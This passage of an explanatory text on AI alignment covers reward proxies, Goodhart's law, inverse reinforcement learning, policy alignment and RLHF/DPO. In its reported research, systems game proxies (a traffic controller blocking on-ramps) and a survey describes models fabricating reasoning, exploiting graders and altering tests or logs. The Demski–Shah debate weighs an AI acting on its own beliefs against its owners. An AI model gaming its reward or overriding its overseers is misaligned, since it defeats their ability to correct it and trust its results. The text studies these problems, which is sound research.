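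Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no amount can fall below zero. As it improves the proxy, it shifts resources away from whatever the proxy omits:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

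Optimizing the proxy helps at first because the company starts with too little revenue and engagement. By the end, the company is worse off than if it had never run the system.

Here the damage stops once diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage has no limit under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, as happens when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimising any fixed proxy that leaves out an attribute then eventually drives true utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the system searches. The result depends on attributes competing for shared resources and on the system optimising indefinitely.

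They also prove that two remedies can work. If the system holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, each gain on a suitable proxy is a gain in true utility. This is hard to do, because the system would have to leave alone a long list of things nobody has written down. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy so that it always covers what currently matters most to them. This guarantees improvement if the system changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something for it. Without that last assumption, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the system off at once.

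### Goodhart's law and when to stop

The rise and fall in the table is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the same geometry of visit counts, and a designer can use the explanation to determine when to stop optimizing.

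Suppose a robot decides how often to vacuum a room and how often to polish an antique table. The proxy reward is 2 for vacuuming and 1 for polishing, but the polish damages the wood, so the true rewards are 2 and −1. The robot starts by doing each job half the time, with a proxy value of 1.5 and a true value of 0.5. It then changes its habits in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, increasing vacuuming twice as fast as polishing. By the time it always vacuums, it polishes 75% of the time, and the proxy and true values have risen to 2.75 and 1.25. It can then raise the proxy further only by polishing more, which takes the proxy up to 3 and the true value down to 1.

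Training improved the true value while the robot could move freely, and the harm began when it reached the edge of what is possible and had to turn. Each turn also makes the proxy rise more slowly for a given change in behaviour, and Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as a warning. If the designer knows that the angle between proxy and truth is at most θ, training should stop as soon as the next step's proxy gain per unit of distance moved in visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy arrow. In the example, that length is 2.24, and the gain per unit of distance is 2.24 on the first stretch and 1 on the second. With θ set to the true angle, about 53 degrees, the threshold is 1.79, so the robot stops before it ruins the table. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.76 and training would continue. That would be correct,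 because every objective within 20 degrees of this proxy gives polishing a positive value.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained policies in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. Each proxy blended the true reward with an unrelated one. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This shows that the effect can occur without a contrived environment, but the percentage depends on how they built the blends, so it isn't an estimate for real systems.

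Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against every objective within the angle and only one of them is true. If polishing had been good for the table, stopping early would have given up the last quarter point. The guarantee fails if the designer underestimates the angle, and estimating it requires some independent information about what people want.

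### Staying near known behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in the behaviour they are used to seeing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some reference policy visits. The true reward multiplied by −1 fails this test. The strict definition counts it as hackable, though nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. In the paper, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on a reasonable proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy.

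In one of their cases, a few automated cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true objective is to keep commutes short, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. A system trained on average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

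Human drivers almost never park on a ramp, so the correlation in normal traffic said nothing about what would happen if cars did. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound that depends on how far a new policy strays from the reference. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of the rewards it receives. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

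Here χ² compares the visit counts of the two policies. If the reference policy does two things equally often and the new one does them 75% and 25% of the time, χ² is 0.25. If the new policy always does something that the reference does 1% of the time, χ² is 99. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 0.25, the subtracted term is 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. With a χ² of 99, the proxy would have to rise by about six standard deviations to guarantee any true gain. If the new policy does something the reference never does, there is no bound.

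They tested a penalty based on this bound in five settings. The table gives the median true value over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin:

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
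| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In every setting, training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, and adding the penalty did better. The table somewhat overstates the improvement, because it uses the penalty strength that worked best on the true objective, which a designer couldn't measure in practice. In the pandemic setting, training directly on the true objective reached −2.65, so the penalty avoided disaster but didn't come close to the best policy. For the language model, the "true" objective was a larger reward model that further training could also have exploited.

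Developers who train language models on human feedback already penalise departures from a reference model, but they usually compare the probabilities of individual actions instead of visit counts. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single reply to a single question, but not over many steps. In the insulin setting, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy on each action but led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Policies trained with penalties on action probabilities did not improve on the reference policy in that setting. The difference matters more as language models take on longer tasks with tools.

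### Proxies in current training

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how the problem appears in language models and argues that every common training signal compresses what people want into something simpler. Reward models learned from human comparisons can favour length, flattery and confident formatting. An AI system that grades answers passes on its own blind spots to the model being trained. Automatic checkers for mathematics and code give objective verdicts, but a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score to a sound proof and to a fabricated argument that reaches the right answer. It also scores the fabrication above an honest admission of failure, which is an inversion in the strict sense if people would prefer the admission.

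Wang and colleagues also propose the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis* to explain why the problem gets worse as models improve. A compressed signal gives the same score to behaviours that people would rank differently. Stronger training searches more thoroughly among those behaviours and tends to settle on the ones that earn the score most easily. Updating the evaluator during training may not help, because the model and the evaluator adapt to each other and can end up sharing a blind spot.

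They expect the exploits to escalate as models become more capable. A model may begin by padding its answers, then fabricate reasoning, then exploit its grader's biases, and finally alter the tests or logs that its grade depends on. This order is a hypothesis and has not been measured. But in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues with OpenAI's o3, the model's beliefs about its grader changed the later snapshot's behaviour far more than the earlier one's, which fits the idea that training can teach a model to optimise for its evaluator.

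## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Designers who can't write down an exact objective might let an AI system infer one by watching people. Someone who drives an extra ten minutes to avoid a motorway, for example, reveals something about how they weigh time against stress. *Inverse reinforcement learning* formalises this inference. It starts with a policy and searches for a reward that explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggest using it to teach a system a skill by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

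A system could also just copy what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the usual reasons for inferring a reward instead. The system may need to outperform the people it watches or act in places where it never saw them, and a reward usually has a much shorter description than a policy.

Ng and Russell assume that the person behaves optimally. A reward fits the behaviour if, in every state, no other action has a higher value than the one the person takes. Suppose a person does the cleaning robot's job and always mops both places. They walk back and forth between A and B whether they mop or sweep, so a reward fits if mopping earns at least as much as sweeping in each place. The original rewards pass this test, and so do the altered ones, which ranked the hated policy 12 above the tolerable 21. A reward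 of 0 for everything also passes, as it would for any behaviour.

Early methods broke such ties by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the designer chooses the tie-breaking rule, and the behaviour provides no evidence for it.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about what they want. A *Boltzmann-rational* person follows the exp(βQ) rule that Pitis derived from axioms, so the more reward a mistake loses, the less often they make it. With β at 1, someone with the original rewards mops B 73% of the time, and someone with the altered rewards mops it 88% of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore tell which of the two rewards the person has, and whether they rank 21 above 12, which would be impossible if the person always acted perfectly.

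### Rewards that give the same ranking

Even full information about a person's ranking of policies doesn't determine a single reward. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from a state s to a next state s′, where γ is the discount. This is *potential-based shaping*. Over the first three steps of a run, the additions come to

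[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel. As the run continues, the first term on the right goes to 0, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy starts from the same state, or the same distribution over states, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If runs can end, Φ has to be 0 in the final states, or a leftover term would favour some endings over others.

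For the cleaning job, let Φ be 0 at A and 10 at B. At a discount of 0.9, each step from A to B gains 9 and each step from B to A loses 10.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep A | 1 | 10 |
| Mop A | 2 | 11 |
| Sweep B | 0 | −10 |
| Mop B | 1 | −9 |

All four policies keep their values, even though anyone reading the right-hand column would think that this person loves A and dreads B. For example, the value of mopping both places is still (11 − 0.9 × 9)/0.19, or 15.26.

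Whether an ambiguity like this matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general test. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that would have produced the same data give the same answer for the intended use. The table applies the test to two kinds of demonstrator, assuming unlimited data about what they would do in every state.

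| Demonstrator | What the data leave open | Enough to find a best policy? | Enough to rank all policies? | Safe in a changed environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | No | No |
| Boltzmann-rational, with known β | Shaping, and moving reward between possible next states | Yes | Yes | No |

Training often stops short of the optimum, so Skalse and colleagues think it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. An optimal demonstrator's behavior doesn't reveal that ranking.

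The last column covers environments that behave differently from the one where the system observed people. Suppose a person carries boxes up a ramp, reaching the shelf 90% of the time and slipping 10% of the time. They value success at 10 and a slip at −10, for an average of 8. A rival reward of 0 for success and 80 for a slip also averages 8, so it predicts the same behaviour. On a wet ramp where half of all attempts end in a slip, the true average falls to 0 and the rival's rises to 40, so a system that had learned the rival reward would prefer wet ramps.

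Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities change. The learned reward could have any average there and still fit the original data perfectly. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, as the ramp rewards do.

One remedy is to watch people in several environments. If the averages are 8 on the dry ramp and 0 on the wet one, only the rewards 10 and −10 fit both. Skalse and colleagues expect this to help more than adding other kinds of data from one environment, because most kinds leave similar ambiguities. But nobody can demonstrate their wishes in every situation. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem: people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

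### Separating goals from mistakes

Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies. A much worse ambiguity appears when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward R and a *planner* p that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

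Take Tom, who eats a biscuit with his tea every afternoon. At least four pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for eating, 0 for abstaining |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for eating, 0 for abstaining |
| Indifferent: eats the biscuit whatever the reward | 0 for both |
| Weak-willed: gives in when a biscuit is on the table | 0 for eating, 1 for abstaining |

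A helpful AI would buy Tom more biscuits if the first pair were right and hide them if the second or fourth were. Watching him for longer wouldn't show which pair is right, since all four predict the same behavior. The construction in the second row works for anyone. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward, then −p acting on −R behaves exactly like p acting on R.

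Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data on behaviour would not solve the problem. They also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the AI's loss at least half the greatest loss possible.

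Scientists face something similar whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and they reason as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the behaviour by running one on the other. So no pair that explains the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
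2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. "Do π, whatever the reward" takes one extra line of code. So does "1 point for whatever π does, 0 for anything else", combined with a planner that grabs the most points available now.
3. A sensible pair contains a lot of further information, because it has to specify how large each of the person's biases is.

In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to get hundreds of such details right. It would also need a position on what counts as an error in cases where people disagree, such as Allais's gambles.

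Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, based mainly on how intricate human biases are and how much judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. They add that nobody has yet found a simple recipe for separating goals from mistakes, despite a long search. The problem of the sign-flipped pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, because turning a sensible account of someone into its opposite takes two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the reverse. They also consider measures of simplicity that count running time as well as length, but these don't solve the problem either.

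### Assumptions, evidence and questions

Nobody who knows Tom would seriously think he is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*, about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. An AI would need some of these too, and the hope is that with only a few it could infer the rest from data.

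The most common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes aren't. Suppose an employee forgets to claim expenses in 19 months out of 20. An observer who assumes random mistakes, with β at 1, will infer that not claiming is worth 2.94 units more to the employee than claiming, since exp(2.94) is about 19. More months of data only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Owain Evans and colleagues built specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and inferred the bias and the preference together. This helps with biases already described.

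Evidence from other situations can also distinguish between explanations of a person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one hand that Bob could hold beats hers, but he has been betting as if he had it. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and trust his confidence more than the odds. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both explain her call. If she had known Bob's cards, her choice would have shown which goal she had.

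Another way to find out is to look at how she decides. If Alice were a computer program, one version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half. Inspecting the program this way works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and the quantities in a human brain aren't labelled at all.

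We could instead ask Alice what she wants. But her answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Alice would say the opposite of what she wants. Questions therefore help only if we assume that people usually mean what they say. That is much safer than assuming that they usually do what is best for them, which is part of the appeal of learning from stated comparisons. Still, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases.

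If some assumption about behaviour is unavoidable, we need to know how wrong it can be before the inference fails. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far a person can depart from the standard models of behaviour before those models lead to faulty conclusions about the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they find that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

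Assuming the wrong discount factor is a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a person is indifferent between a treat worth 1 today and a benefit that arrives in 20 days. If their discount factor is 0.9 per day, the benefit must be worth 8.2 to them when it arrives. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 will infer that it is worth 2.8. If an AI used that estimate to choose for them between the benefit and something worth 3, with both available at the same time, it would wrongly choose the option worth 3.

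Results about what can go wrong undermine the hope that a roughly correct model of people always gives a roughly correct objective. They don't measure how often it goes wrong, though, and a model of behaviour may be good enough for a narrow task such as parking a car. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning and the main methods that learn from feedback share a more basic assumption, that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences. These methods will return a reward even if someone's preferences violate the axioms behind such functions.

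### Beliefs and desires

Even if a person makes no mistakes, we may not be able to infer their goals from their choices, because choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. Someone who does nothing to prepare for an earthquake may think one is very unlikely, or may not care much what happens if one comes.

A job applicant provides a small example. On one description, she thinks that an offer and a rejection are equally likely and values them at 1 and −1. On another, she is more hopeful but would take a rejection harder:

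| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an offer | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value of an offer | 1 | 0.67 |
| Probability × value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a rejection | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of a rejection | −1 | −2 |
| Probability × value | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In both cases she would rather hear of an offer than hear nothing, and rather hear nothing than hear of a rejection. The second description comes from the first by a rule that works for any number of possibilities. Let P be the probability of an event, V its value, and Q the product P × V. Keep Q fixed and replace P with P + cQ, where c is 0.5 in the table. The new value is then

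Q / (P + cQ) = V / (1 + cV).

This rises whenever V rises, as long as 1 + cV stays above zero, so every event keeps its place in her ranking. The new probabilities still add up to 1 because her average value at the start was 0.

The same thing happens with choices. *Probability is real and value is complex*, an essay by the decision theorist Abram Demski, describes a traveller at a fork who might be in either of two worlds. In the first, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the second, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). If all four combinations of world and path are equally likely, going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. The rule from the table changes these values to 0.22 and −0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the traveller with the new values believes that going left has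 a 67% chance of leading to the golden city, instead of 50%. They are an optimist who expects the world to suit their choices and suffers more when it doesn't.

Demski calls this kind of change a *Jeffrey–Bolker rotation*, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It is a "rotation" because it amounts to redrawing the axes on a graph of P against Q. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives Bolker's general formula, in which the new P and the new Q are each a weighted sum of the old P and Q.

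The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't have this problem, because the probabilities in its lotteries are given. Other theories determine a person's probabilities from preferences over arbitrary gambles, but as Broome explains, some of these gambles are impossible. For example, a person may have to imagine that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory, people compare only things that could happen, at the probabilities they actually believe. Those comparisons determine less, unless the person's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit. In that case, 1 + cV would be negative for some event unless c were 0.

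How much this matters is open to dispute. One commenter on Demski's essay prefers to define probability first, through rules for consistent belief, and then bring in values. An AI could also ask people for forecasts, or watch them make small bets on things they don't care about. That would probably reveal most everyday beliefs well enough, though it again relies on assumptions about how people answer and bet. It would work less well for rare disasters, because people have seldom had to put a number on the probability or the harm.

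### Policy alignment

Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, proposes to avoid the problem by never separating beliefs from desires. The AI should rank its own possible policies as the human would, using the human's expectations about where each would lead. On evidence e, it should choose the action a that maximises

Σ P_H(s | the AI does a on evidence e) × U_H(s),

where the sum runs over all possible states of the world s, P_H gives the human's probabilities and U_H the human's values. A value-learning AI would use the same formula with its own probabilities in place of P_H. Every Jeffrey–Bolker rotation of P_H and U_H ranks the AI's actions in the same order, so the AI doesn't need to know which description of the human is correct.

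The two approaches can lead to different actions when the AI and the human disagree about the facts. Suppose a river is rising, and the AI could open a floodgate. Everyone agrees that success would be worth 10, failure −20 and doing nothing 0. The AI thinks opening the gate has a 90% chance of working, which gives it an expected value of 7. The people it works for think the chance is 20%, which gives it an expected value of −14. There is no time to test who is right. The value-learning AI opens the gate, and the policy-aligned AI leaves it shut. Demski thinks the policy-aligned AI does the right thing. He acknowledges that a value-learning AI might have arranged safeguards in advance, since people want a say in big decisions about their future.

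Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner doesn't know that it knows them and would oppose buying. Explaining first would be better, but may not be possible. Demski replied that it depends on what the owner thinks of the AI's judgement. An owner who trusts the AI's beliefs about lotteries will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, so the AI will buy, but an owner who thinks those beliefs are unreliable has no reason to want the ticket. An AI that bought it even when people thought the AI was deluded would also be hard to correct.

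This is a better answer than it may seem, because the formula uses the owner's expectations given that the AI acts on its evidence. If a ticket costs £2 and the prize is £1 million, an owner who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the AI knows the numbers should expect about £10,000 from letting it buy. Shah's case is a problem only for owners who barely trust the AI. The floodgate case is harder, because a mistake could do serious damage and modest trust isn't enough. Whether deferring to people is the better rule there depends on how often the AI is right when they doubt it, and they may have no way to know that.

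Shah also asked how a policy-aligned AI could ever do better than people. In his view, an AI normally improves on human decisions by predicting outcomes better, and policy alignment gives that up. If the AI instead explains its plans until people approve, it is aligned to something it can manipulate. Demski answered that the AI can search through far more plans than a person could, and can use any forecasting method that people trust more than their own judgement. Another commenter doubted this because people may want to be told "the right answer" but don't expect any particular unfamiliar answer to be right, so the AI might have no reason to give it. Demski said he would try to write up a proof that his version could do better than people.

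Part of the disagreement is about what alignment means. Demski argued that people would have no reason to trust even an AI with the true human values and a correct picture of the world, unless it could show them in terms they understood why its picture was correct. Shah said he would be happy with such an AI even if it couldn't explain itself, though he doubted anyone could build one in practice.

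Policy alignment removes only the ambiguity between beliefs and desires. Demski's proposal sets human irrationality aside, but he concedes that real people's beliefs are probably incoherent, so the AI would still have to decide which beliefs to take seriously. That brings back the problem of telling goals from mistakes, now for beliefs as well. The AI also has to estimate P_H and U_H using its own beliefs, and it may act on data that no human could interpret. A third commenter suggested a compromise for anyone who had to build something now, which was to use human values with the AI's beliefs but ask for clarification whenever the result differs too much from what people would approve. This seems sensible when there is time to ask, but there was no time in the floodgate case.

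### Values about things in a person's own model

U_H assigns values to states of the world as the human understands them. An AI with a different and better model of the world has to identify the same things in its own model. John Wentworth named this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, which argues that human values depend on *latent variables*, the things in a person's model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. For example, a parent who wants their child to be happy sees the child smile and hears about school, and infers the child's happiness from both.

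An AI's model of the world may contain nothing that matches what a person wants. For example, an eighteenth-century doctor might want his patients' humours to be in balance, but an AI that knows modern physiology would have no such quantity in its model. The doctor would probably be content with healthy patients, but the AI can't infer that directly from his stated goal. It has to judge what he would want if he stopped believing in humours. Some things people value today, such as dignity or a fair chance, may also have no match in an AI's model.

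People also care about the things themselves, not only their estimates of them. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures from two possible worlds and asks which he prefers. In one, a genocide is taking place in a country the pictures don't show. Based on the pictures, he would rank the two worlds about equally, although he would much prefer the one without the genocide. *The pointers problem distilled*, a short restatement of the argument, warns that an AI trained on such answers would optimise people's estimates of what they value, so suffering would be acceptable as long as nobody could see it.

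Policy alignment handles a simple version of this case. People who understood that a policy consisted of hiding the suffering would expect suffering under it and rank it low without seeing any pictures. They could do this only for policies they understood.

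## Learning an objective from human comparisons

Developers can show someone two pieces of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers, rather than infer an objective from what people do. This works even when the person couldn't perform the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, without writing a reward for backflips. The method later became a standard way to train language models, under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

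### From choices to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues kept three processes running at once:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
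3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links choices to rewards. If two clips have total rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person chooses the first is

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)].

This formula is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, applied to a choice between two clips. The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between the clips. If people choose the first clip 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% preference means a difference of ln 9, or about 2.20. The 75% may come from one wavering person or from a group that splits three to one, but the inferred difference is the same in both cases.

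To fit the reward model, the developer minimises the average of −ln P over the choices people made. Suppose four people compare the same two clips and three choose the first. A predicted difference of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69, while a difference of 1.10 gives 0.56, the lowest possible. If all four choose the first clip, the loss keeps falling as the predicted difference grows, so the choices put no upper limit on that difference.

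People also misclick. If the predicted difference is 10, the formula gives the wrong choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single misclick would badly distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises that probability to about 5%.

With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in most of the simulated robot tasks. With 5,500 comparisons, it learned substantially in most of the seven Atari games but often fell short of training on the true reward.

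### Holding the policy near a reference

For a language model, the two clips become two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, which gives a *reference policy*, π_ref. They collect comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model r. Then they look for the policy π that maximises

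average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π_ref),

where x is a prompt and y an answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new policy's answers. It is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and λ sets its strength.

This problem has an exact solution:

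π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives two answers equally often and people prefer the first 75% of the time, so the rewards are 1.10 and 0. With λ at 1, three candidate policies compare as follows:

| Share of first answer | Average reward | KL | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
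| 75% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The best policy gives the first answer 75% of the time. With λ at 0.5, that share rises to 90%, and with λ at 0.1, the policy gives the second answer about once in 59,000 replies.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same solution to leave out the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + λ ln Z(x).

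The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels, and the predicted choice depends on nothing but the two policies:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ ln[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] − λ ln[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)])).

In the example, the difference between the two logarithms is ln 1.5 − ln 0.5 = ln 3, which recovers the 75%. DPO adjusts the policy without reinforcement learning until this formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it did at least as well as the two-stage method at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text. The policy still optimises a proxy, because the formula for r above defines a reward even if nobody computes it.

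### What the comparisons rank

Evaluators in these schemes rank clips or single answers rather than policies, so deriving a ranking of policies from their judgments requires further assumptions.

For single answers, Rafailov and colleagues show that if two rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy under the penalty. Like potential-based shaping, adding such an amount does not change the ranking of policies. The data therefore determine this ranking if people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and the comparisons cover every answer.

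Learning an objective from comparisons is harder for longer tasks. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe three situations in which, if people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards, unlimited comparisons fail to determine even the best policy.

Comparisons of outcomes can fail to determine which action is better when people never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins half the time and otherwise earns −1. The risk is worth taking if a win is worth 1.1, but not if it is worth 0.9. In both cases, an evaluator who never errs prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the data are identical. If people instead err at the rates given by the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time when it is worth 1.1 and 71% when it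 is worth 0.9. We can then tell from their choices whether the risk is worth taking, although it would take roughly 500 comparisons of this one pair to tell the two rates apart. The method infers how strong a preference is from how often people go against it, so it relies heavily on human inconsistency.

Adding a constant to every reward can also change the best policy when runs vary in length. In a maze with a reward of -1 per step, adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1. Comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the exit forever. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length runs from their tasks for a different reason. The end of a run could itself reveal information about the goal.

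In the last case, each clip contains a single step. The discount then has no effect on any comparison, so it can't be inferred from the data.

### When people judge by regret

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge a clip by summing its rewards. They propose that people look at how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. They call this shortfall *regret*, a quantity and not a feeling. For an action a in a state s it is

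V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses 1 per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The best possible return from the start is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the robot can still achieve that, so the regret is 0. After two steps away, it needs seven more steps, for a total of −9 and a regret of 4. If regret replaces reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that 98% of people choose the first clip.

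The two models also differ in how they treat luck. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win brings a high reward but was still a poor decision, and only the regret model penalizes the decision.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known rewards and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. On held-out choices, the summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The two models thus gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model describes the choices better, but most of what drove them remains unexplained. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when comparisons were scarce, though both models succeeded when there were plenty.

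*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) explains why the standard method works as well as it does. If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by summed reward, the fitted function approximates the *optimal advantage*, which is the negative of regret. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so a policy that maximises this function is optimal. The exact optimal advantage is the true reward after potential-based shaping with Φ = V*, so it also preserves the ranking of all policies.

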